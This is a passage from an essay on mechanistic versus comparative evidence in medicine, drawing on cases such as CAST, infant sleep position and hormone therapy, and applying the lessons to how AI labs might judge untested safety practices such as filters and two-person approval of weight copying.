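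The last case is a trial whose result almost nobody believes. In 2000, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients hospitalized with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups. Somebody then said a short prayer for one group, years after the patients had recovered or died. Mortality was similar in both groups, but the prayer group had had shorter fevers (p = 0.04) and hospital stays (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the prayer did nothing. Leibovici concluded jokingly that his design was flawless and proved that the prayer had an effect.

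Williamson thinks that people reject this conclusion because established science leaves no room for a prayer to affect a past illness. He argues that EBM cannot account for this rejection, because EBM ranks knowledge of mechanisms below a randomised trial. Howick replies that the trial's own faults are enough reason to reject the conclusion. The differences were tiny, and it is unclear whether Leibovici chose those outcomes in advance. A researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Howick would also expect a real effect to show up consistently in other unbiased trials.

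Most readers would have rejected the result even without those faults. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 1% chance if it does not. If a doctor thought beforehand that an antibiotic was as likely to work as not, a positive result should raise her confidence to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.005), or about 99%. If she gave retroactive prayer one chance in a million of working, the same result should raise it only to about one in 12,500. The results differ because her knowledge of mechanisms made prayer much less plausible to her before the trial.

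However, the calculation shows only that she should weigh what she knows about mechanisms together with the trial, which Howick also allows. It does not show that she needs to establish a mechanism separately. Her starting estimate could also be badly wrong, as it was for doctors who thought nothing could live in the stomach.

### Whether mechanisms let bias back in

EBM's founders distrusted mechanisms partly because experts could use them to defend what they already believed. Several critics fear that Evidential Pluralism will revive this habit. Miriam Solomon, quoted by Jones and colleagues, observes that accounts of mechanisms are typically incomplete but give the illusion of a complete and often linear story. Further mechanisms may be hidden anywhere in it. Wilde also mentions an argument that, at least in the social sciences, somebody can almost always propose a plausible mechanism.

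Howick's main concern in a later paper is that giving mechanisms more weight "plays into the hands of industry", because a company could use them to win approval for a drug without good trials. He believes that pluralists would have supported approving the drugs for irregular heartbeats, which improved a surrogate outcome but increased deaths. Bennett Holman calls EBM+ "friction-free", meaning that its supporters study the structure of inferences and neglect the influence of research funders. Holman and a colleague also point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that its manufacturer abandoned after American regulators had approved it early, largely on mechanistic evidence that appears to have been weak.

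Andreoletti and Teira object that pluralists rely on standards, which they argue companies can game more easily than rules. A regulator following a rule might approve any drug with two positive randomised trials, while one applying a standard has discretion to decide whether the evidence as a whole establishes that a drug works.

Jones, Wilde, Williamson and their colleagues reply that mechanistic studies can use many research designs, as Marchionni and Reijula also argue, so it makes no sense to place them all at the bottom of an evidence hierarchy. Reviewers can check each study for bias, as they already do with trials, and can write new checklists for designs that lack one. This reply answers critics who assume that the studies are poor, but not Solomon's worry about mechanisms that nobody has thought to study, since reviewers can only check studies that exist.

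Comparative studies are the better answer to Solomon. If an unknown pathway cancels a treatment's benefit, treated patients will do no better than untreated ones, whatever researchers expected from the mechanism. Jones and colleagues make this point, and add that mechanistic studies can in turn expose a spurious correlation. This seems right for treatments with both kinds of evidence. But it doesn't help a lab with an untested safety practice, because the lab has no comparison to show what its explanation left out.

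They also argue that examining all the relevant studies makes cherry-picking harder and reduces the effect of bias in any one of them. They acknowledge that this works poorly if the studies share the same biases. They suggest that companies are often less involved in funding mechanistic studies than comparative ones, at least in medicine. The opposite may be true of AI safety, because the labs control access to the models, logs and employees that a mechanistic study would need to examine.

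The pluralists have the stronger argument about the heart drugs. Nobody had established a correlation between taking the drugs and living longer, so according to their thesis nobody had established that the drugs saved lives. Jones and colleagues claim more generally that Evidential Pluralism sets a stricter standard, because researchers must also be confident that further studies will not overturn the result. That is true for a drug with one good trial. But pluralists also allow strong mechanistic evidence to make up for limited comparisons, as IARC did with aristolochic acid. A company with a weak trial and an impressive account of how its drug works would ask for the same treatment, so Howick's worry about money is still partly justified.

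To limit discretion, Jones and colleagues recommend procedures like IARC's. Separate groups of specialists grade the human, animal and mechanistic evidence, and a fixed table converts the grades into an overall classification. The agency publishes its experts' declared interests beforehand and lets the public and industry observe. The table is the kind of rule Andreoletti and Teira favour, although experts still have to decide whether evidence counts as "strong" or "limited".

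The procedure also takes many people and a lot of time. Williamson (2021), in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, describes an evaluation of three chemicals that involved 35 people, about a year of preparation, a week of meetings and more than a year of further work on the report. He found very few reviews of treatments that assessed mechanistic evidence systematically. Jones and colleagues describe a small demonstration on face-mask mandates, but they leave future research to show that Evidential Pluralism gives more reliable conclusions than EBM's usual methods. Their reply shows that reviewers can control bias if they follow strict procedures, but it gives no reason to trust a company that assesses the mechanism behind its own product without such procedures.

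### What follows for untested practices

In all of the disputed cases, people had some observations of what happened with and without the supposed cause, and the argument was about whether they also needed a mechanism. AI labs usually have a proposed mechanism but no established correlation. Gillies's weaker thesis does not help them, because it relaxes the requirement for a mechanism but still requires the correlation. Under either version of the thesis, a mechanism alone does not establish that a practice works.

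The word "normally" in the thesis leaves room for exceptions, and one of them matters for safety. Williamson notes that a cause may make no difference to how often its effect occurs if something else would have produced the effect anyway. Labs create this situation when they use several safeguards at once. If a filter blocks a dangerous request that the model would have refused anyway, the filter stopped the request, but harm would be no more common without it. The lab could find out what the filter contributes by disabling the model's refusals in a test and comparing results with the filter on and off. A missing correlation therefore does not prove that a safeguard is useless, but the lab still needs some comparison.

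Williamson makes another exception for absences. A prevented accident did not happen, so strictly speaking no mechanism can end in it. In such cases researchers don't need to find a mechanism, which labs can often supply, but they still need to find a correlation.

Howick disagrees with the thesis here too, since he accepts mechanistic reasoning on its own if it is good enough. If the thesis is right, a lab that adopts an untested practice is acting on a claim that nobody has established. The lab may still have good reasons to adopt it, such as that the practice needs few resources or the danger is severe, but it has to defend the decision on those grounds and cannot say the practice is known to work.

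## When a mechanism alone can be enough

Howick accepts a treatment on mechanistic reasoning alone if the reasoning meets two conditions. First, knowledge of the mechanisms must be "not incomplete", meaning that researchers have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and know how they behave when somebody intervenes on them. Second, whoever draws the conclusion must explicitly consider that the mechanisms are complex and probabilistic.

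The first condition can be met because it is worded as a double negative. Nobody can prove that knowledge of a mechanism is complete, but a critic can point to a gap, and Howick thinks people should judge evidence by whether it overcomes the obvious flaws. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), an earlier statement of the same idea, argues that doctors should not distrust all mechanistic reasoning just because some of it is poor, since they do not distrust all trials when a badly designed one gives poor evidence.

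Both conditions are hard to satisfy in medicine. Howick mentions a chart of human metabolism, the process that every swallowed drug goes through, which has 49 explanatory notes, some of them about steps whose order is unknown. Even a familiar mechanism can react unexpectedly to a new drug. Researchers first tested sildenafil, later sold as Viagra, as a treatment for high blood pressure. It did little for blood pressure but caused erections. Probability matters too, since most mechanisms do not produce their effect every time. Scientists understand fairly well how smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never get it.

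### Radiotherapy for goitres

Howick's example of reasoning that meets both conditions is the treatment of large goitres, which are enlarged thyroid glands that can obstruct the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks the goitre, which widens the airway and lets air flow more easily, so the patient should breathe better. Howick sees no obvious gap in this chain, and he also considers how it could go wrong. Radiotherapy briefly makes the thyroid swell, so he predicts an improvement only in the longer term. Comparative studies had found no severe side effects and no sign that the treatment sometimes makes the condition worse. Researchers still ran a trial to see whether patients breathed better. The patients did, and Howick asks whether a trial with such a predictable result was ethical.

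Comparative studies had already supported most of the chain in Howick's example, though he presents it as a case in which nobody needed one. The study he cites for the shrinkage is a randomised, double-blind trial. Comparative studies also ruled out the most worrying offsetting pathways. Doctors had to rely on the mechanism only for the last step, from a smaller obstruction to easier breathing. The example therefore supports only the narrower claim that doctors can sometimes skip a trial of the final outcome when others have tested the rest of the chain and the remaining step is secure.

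That step is unusually secure here because it is short, it depends on how air moves through a tube, and a goitre does not adapt to treatment. Many chains at AI labs end in a less predictable step. A lab may have found in testing that a filter blocks nine in ten dangerous requests, but an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it, switch to another company's model or give up. The lab cannot tell from the test which of these attackers usually do.

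Howick uses the goitre case against the Russo-Williamson thesis, since doctors knew of a mechanism but had no direct comparison of patients' breathing. Supporters of the thesis can reply, as Jones and colleagues do, that in certain circumstances knowledge of a mechanism can also support the claim that cause and effect are correlated. If doctors know every important pathway from radiotherapy to breathing, they can infer that treated patients will breathe better before anyone compares them. The two sides then agree about the goitre case, and both require knowledge that few labs have about their safety practices.

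### Parachutes

In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a parody in the *British Medical Journal* in which they searched for randomised trials of parachutes. They found none, and suggested that the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for such a trial. Doctors have since cited the parody to argue that some treatments are too obviously effective to test.

Vinay Prasad and his colleagues replied in 2018 that most medical practices are not parachutes. They looked up treatments that medical authors had compared to parachutes and found that researchers had run trials of most of them. Only a minority of the tested treatments had shown a clear benefit. The medical authors had presumably thought the mechanism was as obvious as a parachute's.

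Parachutes are also not a case of mechanism alone. People know what usually happens to someone who falls from a great height without a parachute, and what usually happens to someone who jumps with one. This comparison is informal, but the difference is far too large for confounding to explain. Suppose that 99% of people die without a parachute and 1% die with one. The formula that required about 4,700 lab-years per arm to detect a halving of a 1% accident rate would require fewer than one jumper per arm. (The formula is unreliable for such tiny samples, but a handful of jumps would settle the matter.)

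A safety practice resembles a parachute only if the harm is almost certain without it and almost impossible with it. Most labs without an internal audit team will get through any given year without a catastrophe, so the benefit of an audit team is not obvious in the same way. Withholding a dangerous model from release is closer to a parachute. The public cannot misuse a model they have no access to, and no trial is needed to establish this. But withholding the model may not reduce the number of people harmed, because someone may steal it or a competitor may release a similar one.

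### Judging the evidence for each link

Most arguments for safety practices fall between the goitre case and a mere story, so people need a way to judge how well the evidence supports each link. Aronson and colleagues list conditions for strong mechanistic reasoning about drugs. Researchers should ideally show each key feature of the mechanism in several kinds of tissue and several species. They should also show that strengthening, weakening or abolishing it changes the result. They should use different methods, and doses that could occur in a living body. Knowing how the mechanism unfolds over time also strengthens the reasoning.

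Most of these conditions have counterparts for safety practices. The table applies them to the hypothetical rule that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights, and to the link in its mechanism where the second employee notices a malicious request.

| Condition for a drug | Counterpart for the two-approval rule |
|---|---|
| The mechanism works in several tissues and species | Employees notice fake malicious requests in several teams and at several labs |
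| Strengthening it changes the result | Employees notice more of them when they have more time for each request |
| Weakening it changes the result | Employees notice fewer when they are in a hurry |
| Different methods agree | Fake requests and records of real refusals lead to the same conclusion |
| The dose is realistic | Employees have their normal workload during the test |
| Researchers know the time course | Employees notice about as many after a year as in the first month |

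Supporters of EBM+, the programme for giving mechanisms more weight in medicine, published a fuller grading procedure in 2018. Reviewers first ask how well scientists understand the research methods used and their typical errors, and how closely the experimental system resembles the patients in question. These two criteria conflict, because cells in a dish are easier to understand than a living animal but less like a patient. Reviewers also check whether any surrogate outcome lies on the causal path to the real outcome.

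Next they evaluate the implementation, meaning whether the researchers guarded against the errors their methods are prone to. Finally they consider whether the results are stable. A result is more stable if independent methods produce it, similar studies agree, and the mechanism keeps working when background conditions change.

The reviewers then grade the claim itself as established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. A claim gets a lower grade if an offsetting pathway is likely, if the mechanism is too complex to predict, or if the evidence comes only from a similar mechanism elsewhere. When the whole process depends on one critical step, evidence about that step counts most.

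The grade reflects both how likely the claim is to be true and how far new evidence could change that estimate. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in a claim but knows of an unread study that will either raise her confidence to 100% or lower it to 50%. She cannot call the claim even provisionally established, because her confidence is not stable. A claim with little support beyond theory or intuition counts as speculative.

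Under this procedure, the claim that a treatment works gets the lower of two grades, one for the correlation and one for the mechanism.

### Grading the case for mask mandates

Laws that required face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic are a useful test because they work only if people change their behaviour. *Applying evidential pluralism to evidence-based law* (Trofimov and Williamson, 2025) assessed these laws, along with bans on using hand-held phones while driving and taxes on sugar. Jones and colleagues describe the mask review in detail to demonstrate the method. The reviewers divided the supposed benefit into a correlation and a two-part mechanism, and graded each.

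| Claim | Some of the evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates are correlated with fewer infections | Studies of all 50 American states and of 188 nations | Established |
| Mandates make more people wear masks | Surveys in five cities, and a study of about 110,000 people that linked local mandates to a threefold increase | Provisionally established |
| Mask wearing reduces infections | A comparison of 196 countries, systematic reviews, and an experiment in which the virus stayed infectious in the air for hours | Established |

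The claim about behaviour got the lower grade because the studies came from too few countries. A mechanism can be graded no higher than its weakest part, so the reviewers graded the whole mechanism as provisionally established. But they also considered the correlation so consistent that some mechanism had to be producing it, so they concluded that mandates work. Comparative studies therefore decided the final grade, even though the review was designed to show the value of mechanisms.

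The reviewers also looked for a pathway that could offset the benefit of masks. As Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2024) explain in *How should we integrate diverse evidence when evaluating policies?*, people who have to wear masks might neglect other precautions, such as keeping their distance. The reviewers concluded that the evidence counted against this. It was sensible to check, because a safeguard at a lab can also lead people to neglect other precautions. An engineer who knows that a filter will catch dangerous answers may spend less time training the model to refuse.

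Their grade for the last link seems too generous. A prominent review of 18 trials had found that masks make little or no difference. They treated that review as inconclusive, partly because most of the trials took place outside the pandemic and measured protection of the wearer, not of other people. That is reasonable, but the favourable evidence was also weak. One of the supporting reviews covered four trials and 71 observational studies, and its authors rated all the trials at high risk of bias and most of the observational studies as worse.

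Other researchers have not found the question settled. The systematic review *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* reports that the benefit of masks is well established in controlled settings, but that evidence from everyday settings is limited and mixed. Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, examined 66 systematic reviews of masks and found widely varying conclusions. They blame some of the confusion on reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge the studies. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, contrast a 2023 review restricted to trials, which called the evidence weak and conflicting, with a 2024 review that added mechanistic evidence and called it strong and definitive. They plan a fuller review that combines both kinds of evidence.

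Knowledge of mechanisms can also help reviewers interpret studies that find no effect. The supplementary tables for Greenhalgh and colleagues' *The mask efficacy controversy reconsidered* separate studies that provide credible evidence about masks from studies that could not test the question or whose null result was "mechanistically expected". If hardly anybody in a trial wore the mask, the trial could not have detected a benefit. But reviewers can use the same reasoning to explain away any disappointing result. They guard against this by writing down which studies would be a fair test before they see the results.

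### Showing a danger and showing a benefit

Mechanisms can more easily show that something is dangerous than that it helps. IARC, the international cancer agency, lists benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot, coal tar and tobacco smoke, as carcinogenic to humans. People almost always encounter it in a mixture, so researchers cannot compare people exposed to it alone with unexposed people. The agency relied instead on experiments in which the chemical caused tumours in animals, and on detailed knowledge of how it acts in the body. Human cells convert it into a compound that attaches to DNA and causes mutations, and researchers have found the same kind of mutations in the lung tumours of people who breathed smoke containing it.

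IARC classifies the agents it evaluates as carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic or not classifiable. According to Jones and colleagues, it can classify an agent as carcinogenic with only limited evidence from humans if the evidence from animals is sufficient and the mechanistic evidence is strong. Some critics think the agency's methods produce false alarms. Its defenders reply that it classifies only a small minority of agents as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic. This reply is incomplete, because the agency could still be wrong about some agents in that minority.

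The agency's task is easier than Howick's because a hazard requires only one working pathway. Suppose an intervention affects an outcome through n pathways, with effects e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ that add up. To show that it can cause harm, researchers need to find one pathway that does harm in some circumstances. To show that it helps overall, they need to know the sign of

e₁ + e₂ + ... + eₙ

and this sum includes any pathways that nobody has discovered. Tamoxifen, a drug for breast cancer, illustrates the difference. IARC lists it as carcinogenic because it can cause cancer in the lining of the womb, although it also prevents some breast cancers. Both facts are true, and a doctor who wants to know whether a patient should take it has to weigh them.

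The same asymmetry exists at AI labs. Testers who get a model to give working instructions for a weapon have shown that its safeguards can fail, but a month of unsuccessful attempts does not show that nobody else will succeed. A lab can therefore justify a warning with less mechanistic evidence than it needs to justify reassurance. Neither result shows how many people would be harmed. IARC's top group has the same limit, since it includes agents that cause many cancers and agents that cause few.

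### Multiplying the links

Howick's second condition requires people to consider that each link may fail. Suppose a chain has five links, each with a 90% chance of holding, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If a mechanism has five independent links and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. At 90% per link, the chance rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, but an independent 20% chance that an offsetting pathway cancels the whole effect lowers it to 0.59 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47. The practice is then more likely to fail than to work, even though each link is very likely to hold.

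These numbers are the chance that a practice works at all, not the size of its effect. A practice with a 47% chance of working may still be worth adopting if it requires few resources.

Grading a chain by its weakest link can also overstate the chance that the whole chain holds. If five independent links each have a 90% chance of holding, the grade would correspond to 90%, but the whole chain has a 59% chance. The difference was small for mask mandates, whose mechanism had two parts, but it grows with each added link.

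In practice the links are rarely independent. Howick warns that mechanisms in the body may affect one another, which makes their overall effect hard to infer, and the same is true in organisations. If we know only that each of five links has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50% (if no two links ever fail together) to 90% (if one link never fails without the others).

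Links often succeed or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose half of all labs are careful, so that all five links hold, and at the other half each link has an 80% chance of holding. The average is still 90% per link, but the chance that the whole chain holds at a randomly chosen lab is (1 + 0.33) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.66, rather than the 0.59 it would be if the links were independent. This is also a reason to ask what kind of lab is adopting the practice, since the chance is 1 at a careful lab and 0.33 at the others.

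One link can also make the next less likely to hold. Under the two-approval rule, the storage system stops clumsy thieves who try to copy the weights without approval, so the requests that reach the second employee come from thieves who know how to make a request look routine. If the lab tested that employee with clumsy requests, it will overestimate the chance that the second link holds. To find the chance that the whole chain holds, the lab has to multiply the chance that the first link holds by the chance that the second holds *given that the first did*, and so on for each later link.

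A lab can avoid some of these estimates by testing several links in one exercise. If its security team poses as a thief and goes through the whole process, it tests the storage system and the employee together, so nobody has to assume that they are independent. When a lab can test only one link, it should usually choose the most doubtful one. With four independent links at 95% and one at 50%, the chain has a 41% chance of holding. Confirming the doubtful link would raise that to 81%, while confirming one of the others would raise it only to 43%.

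### Whether a chain is ever complete

Miriam Solomon doubts that anybody knows a mechanism completely enough to make predictions from it alone, because further mechanisms may always be hidden. In passages discussed by Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, she suggests that as researchers learned more about cystic fibrosis, they mostly discovered how complicated it was, and the effects of treatments became no easier to predict. She considers mechanistic reasoning valuable for proposing treatments, but thinks comparative studies should then determine whether they work.

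Howick could answer that doctors need only knowledge without obvious gaps. They do not know everything about breathing either, and their prediction about goitres was correct. Solomon also writes elsewhere that knowing more about mechanisms makes accurate predictions more likely. If so, such knowledge is evidence, even if weak, because it raises the probability that a treatment works. But this answer depends on people noticing the gaps, and doctors who prescribed the drugs for irregular heartbeats did not notice the one in their own reasoning.

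Auker-Howlett and Wilde respond differently. They leave open whether Solomon is right about mechanistic reasoning by itself, and defend what they call reinforced reasoning, which uses evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation. Their example is hepatitis C, a viral liver disease that doctors used to treat with interferon and ribavirin. Interferon leaves the body quickly, so even with three doses a week, patients had too little of it on two days out of seven, and the virus kept multiplying. Attaching a polymer to the interferon keeps it in the body longer. Auker-Howlett and Wilde argue that evidence of this mechanism helped to justify the switch to the new version. Even if knowledge of the mechanism was incomplete, the comparison of patients on the old and new versions would still have captured the net effect.

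A lab with no outcome data cannot reinforce its whole argument in this way, but it can reinforce parts of it. Suppose it introduces the two-approval rule for a random half of its teams and sends fake malicious requests to all of them. If fewer fake thefts succeed in the teams with the rule, the lab has comparative evidence for the part of the mechanism that runs from the rule to the blocked copy. If something unknown weakens the rule in that part, such as employees approving their friends' requests, it will reduce the measured difference as long as it also happens in the test. Solomon's objection then applies only to side effects the test does not measure and to the steps outside the test, which are fewer the closer the test comes to the harm itself.

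### A checklist for mechanistic arguments

Anyone assessing an argument for an untested safety practice can ask:

1. Which harm should become rarer, and what has to happen at each link between the practice and that harm?
2. What evidence supports each link, and does it come from a similar setting or only from an analogy?
3. Has anybody strengthened, weakened or removed the practice under realistic conditions and measured what changed?
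4. Which link is the most doubtful, assuming that the earlier ones hold?
5. What else might employees, attackers or models do because of the practice, and has anybody checked?
6. What is the longest stretch of the chain that somebody has tested in one piece, and how close does it come to the harm?
7. What result would show that the practice does not work, and did its supporters say so in advance?

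## How well-reasoned treatments failed

Supporters of evidence-based medicine distrust mechanistic reasoning largely because some treatments that doctors had good reason to expect would work harmed patients instead. Three often-cited examples are drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, the advice to lay infants on their stomachs, and hormone replacement therapy. Researchers have since tested enough of the steps in the reasoning behind each one to show roughly where it went wrong.

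### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, usually without noticing. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even among those whose hearts pumped equally well. They also knew that an extra beat can trigger a fast, disordered rhythm in the ventricles, a common cause of sudden death. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra beats very effectively, so they seemed likely to prevent some of these deaths.

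More than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). Regulators had approved the drugs only for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. The cardiologist James Maloney writes that no data supported giving the drugs routinely to people who merely had frequent extra beats.

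The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs, and researchers randomised only those in whom a drug had suppressed the extra beats. As of March 1989, they had randomised 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Because a drug had already improved the surrogate outcome in every randomised patient, the trial tested only the last link in the reasoning, that fewer extra beats would lead to fewer deaths.

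In April 1989 the trial's safety board found far more deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide than among those on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The table shows the final figures, covering an average of ten months per patient, from *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
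|---|---|---|
| Disordered heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The preliminary figures were 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The 3.6-fold risk often quoted from the *Preliminary report* covers non-fatal cardiac arrests as well as deaths from disordered rhythms. In the final figures, deaths from disordered rhythms alone were about 2.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo.

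Howick repeats an estimate that such drugs killed more people every year than were killed in action in the whole Vietnam War, which would mean more than 40,000 a year if only American troops are counted. This looks too high for encainide and flecainide alone. If all 200,000 users had been like the trial's patients, the two drugs would have caused about 10,000 extra deaths in ten months, and many users had other conditions. The estimate may include other drugs of the same kind.

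Echt and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) used the trial's data to examine which event each patient had first: death or cardiac arrest, new or worse chest pain, or another heart attack that the patient survived. One of these events occurred in 131 patients on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events were fatal on the drugs, compared with 17 on placebo. Greenberg and colleagues concluded that the drugs probably did not cause more episodes in which the heart muscle ran short of blood, but made those episodes much more likely to kill.

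This was an analysis after the fact, and it assumed that most of the events began with a shortage of blood supply. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, a 2025 study of related drugs, describes another comparison that gives the analysis some support. The CAST drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients who had had a type of heart attack that tends to leave more living muscle exposed to another loss of blood supply, and by 1.7 in the others.

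Doctors already knew that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms as well as prevent them, but nobody had measured which effect was larger in these patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe the offsetting mechanism as unsuspected. But Maloney reports that the drugs' official labelling already stated that they could make rhythm problems worse in some patients, and that advertisements in medical journals had played this down.

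*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk. They stopped that part early too, after an excess of deaths in the first weeks of treatment. All three drugs act on the same channels in heart cells, so they could have shared a side effect that other treatments would avoid. But beta blockers, another class of drug, also count against the original reasoning. Maloney notes that they improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. If so, suppressing extra beats was neither sufficient nor necessary for saving lives.

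Doctors can also over-generalise from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, in whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

### Putting infants to sleep on their stomachs

In the 1950s the paediatrician Benjamin Spock warned in his best-selling childcare book that a baby who vomits while lying on its back is more likely to choke. He also worried that the baby's head would flatten on one side. Later, doctors in intensive care units found that premature babies with lung problems often breathed better on their stomachs, which seemed to support laying healthy babies on their stomachs at home.

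Nobody ran a randomised trial of the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The evidence against it came from case-control studies, which compared how babies who died and similar babies who survived had been put to sleep. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) pooled these studies in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* and found that data available by 1970 already linked sleeping on the front to roughly three times the odds of sudden infant death, meaning the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. The estimate was imprecise at first, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47, but later studies gave similar results. Most campaigns to put babies on their backs began only around 1990. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that acting on the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe,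 the United States and Australasia.

Those estimates assume that parents and doctors would have trusted a few small studies over what seemed like common sense. But the later campaigns provide a good check on the studies. In the United States, the share of babies sleeping on their stomachs fell from more than 70% to about 20% during the 1990s, and the rate of sudden infant death fell by more than 40%. Suppose that stomach sleeping triples the risk. If a share s of babies sleep that way, the overall rate is proportional to

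(1 − s) + 3s = 1 + 2s

so a drop in s from 0.7 to 0.2 should reduce the rate from 2.4 to 1.4 units, or by 42%. Other things changed in the same years, including how coroners classified some deaths, but the close match makes it hard to attribute most of the decline to them.

The idea that babies are more likely to choke on their backs was probably wrong from the start. When a baby lies on its back, the windpipe is above the gullet, so milk that comes up has to rise further to enter the airway. On its stomach, the positions are reversed. Deaths from choking did not noticeably increase after the campaigns for back sleeping. Researchers are still not sure how stomach sleeping kills. The baby may breathe in its own exhaled air, overheat, or fail to wake when short of oxygen.

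Howick lists the advice to put babies to sleep face down among treatments that doctors based on wrongly identified mechanisms. Doctors also overlooked the position's other effects on breathing and waking, which they would have needed to know about even if it had prevented some choking.

Individual doctors were very unlikely to discover the error from their own patients. Suppose the risk of sudden death was 2 in 1,000 for babies who slept on their stomachs and 0.7 in 1,000 for those who slept on their backs. A doctor with 100 new babies a year would see about one death every five years if they all slept on their stomachs, and one every fourteen years if they all slept on their backs. She could follow the wrong advice for most of her career without noticing anything unusual. Researchers discovered the error by combining data on deaths among many doctors' patients.

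### Hormone replacement therapy

Hormone replacement therapy had more evidence behind it than the other two treatments. The mechanism was that oestrogen improves blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, and there were also large studies of women who had taken it. One study that Howick describes compared the records of 2,656 women who took oestrogen with those of 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women who took it seemed less likely to die of any cause except cancer. Other studies gave similar results, so doctors appeared to have both the mechanism and the correlation that Russo and Williamson ask for.

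The correlation was visibly flawed. Howick notes that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones are unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, perhaps in wealth or where they lived, and some of those differences could also have affected their hearts. A pluralist could fairly say that nobody had established a suitable correlation.

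An early warning came in 1998 from the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study. Hulley, Grady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to placebo or to oestrogen with progestin, a second hormone. The hormones improved blood fats as expected. LDL cholesterol, which contributes to blocked arteries, was 11% lower than on placebo, and HDL cholesterol, which doctors then considered protective, was 10% higher. But almost as many women had a heart attack or died of heart disease on hormones (172) as on placebo (176). Many doctors could still hope that the therapy would help women without heart disease.

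The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, again comparing the two hormones with placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks outweighed the benefits. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported that, for every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers. There were also 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

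The extra heart cases among women on the therapy were mostly heart attacks that they survived, and overall deaths were about equal in the two groups, although Howick says that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease. The trial is still strong evidence against using these hormones to protect the heart. Clots in the lungs also roughly doubled among women on the therapy, which directly contradicts one of the supposed links, that oestrogen makes clots less likely.

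In a companion trial, women who had had a hysterectomy took oestrogen alone, which had no clear effect on heart disease. Progestin may therefore account for some of the harm in the main trial, but oestrogen alone did not produce the benefit doctors had expected.

Some researchers then argued that the therapy protects women who start it soon after menopause, while their arteries are still healthy, and that most women in the trial had started too late. Rossouw and colleagues examined this in 2007 by combining the two trials. Compared with women on placebo, women on hormones had 0.76 times the risk of coronary heart disease if they were less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 times if they were ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.28 times if they were twenty or more years past it. The trend did not meet the researchers' criterion for statistical significance, and the apparent benefit in the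 group closest to menopause could have been due to chance. In 2016, Hodis, Mack and colleagues published a trial in which oestrogen slowed the thickening of an artery wall in women who started within six years of menopause, but not in those who started after ten.

This explanation may be right, but it relies on a plausible mechanism, a subgroup of a larger trial and a surrogate outcome, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the original argument. Howick considers the 2002 trial enough to show that the therapy is likely to harm women over 60, whichever side is right about younger women.

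### Where the reasoning broke

Doctors made four main kinds of mistake in these and similar cases. The table lists each kind with a check that could have exposed it.

| Mistake | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate did not carry through to the outcome | Hormones improved blood fats without preventing heart attacks | Find out whether other treatments that change the surrogate also change the outcome |
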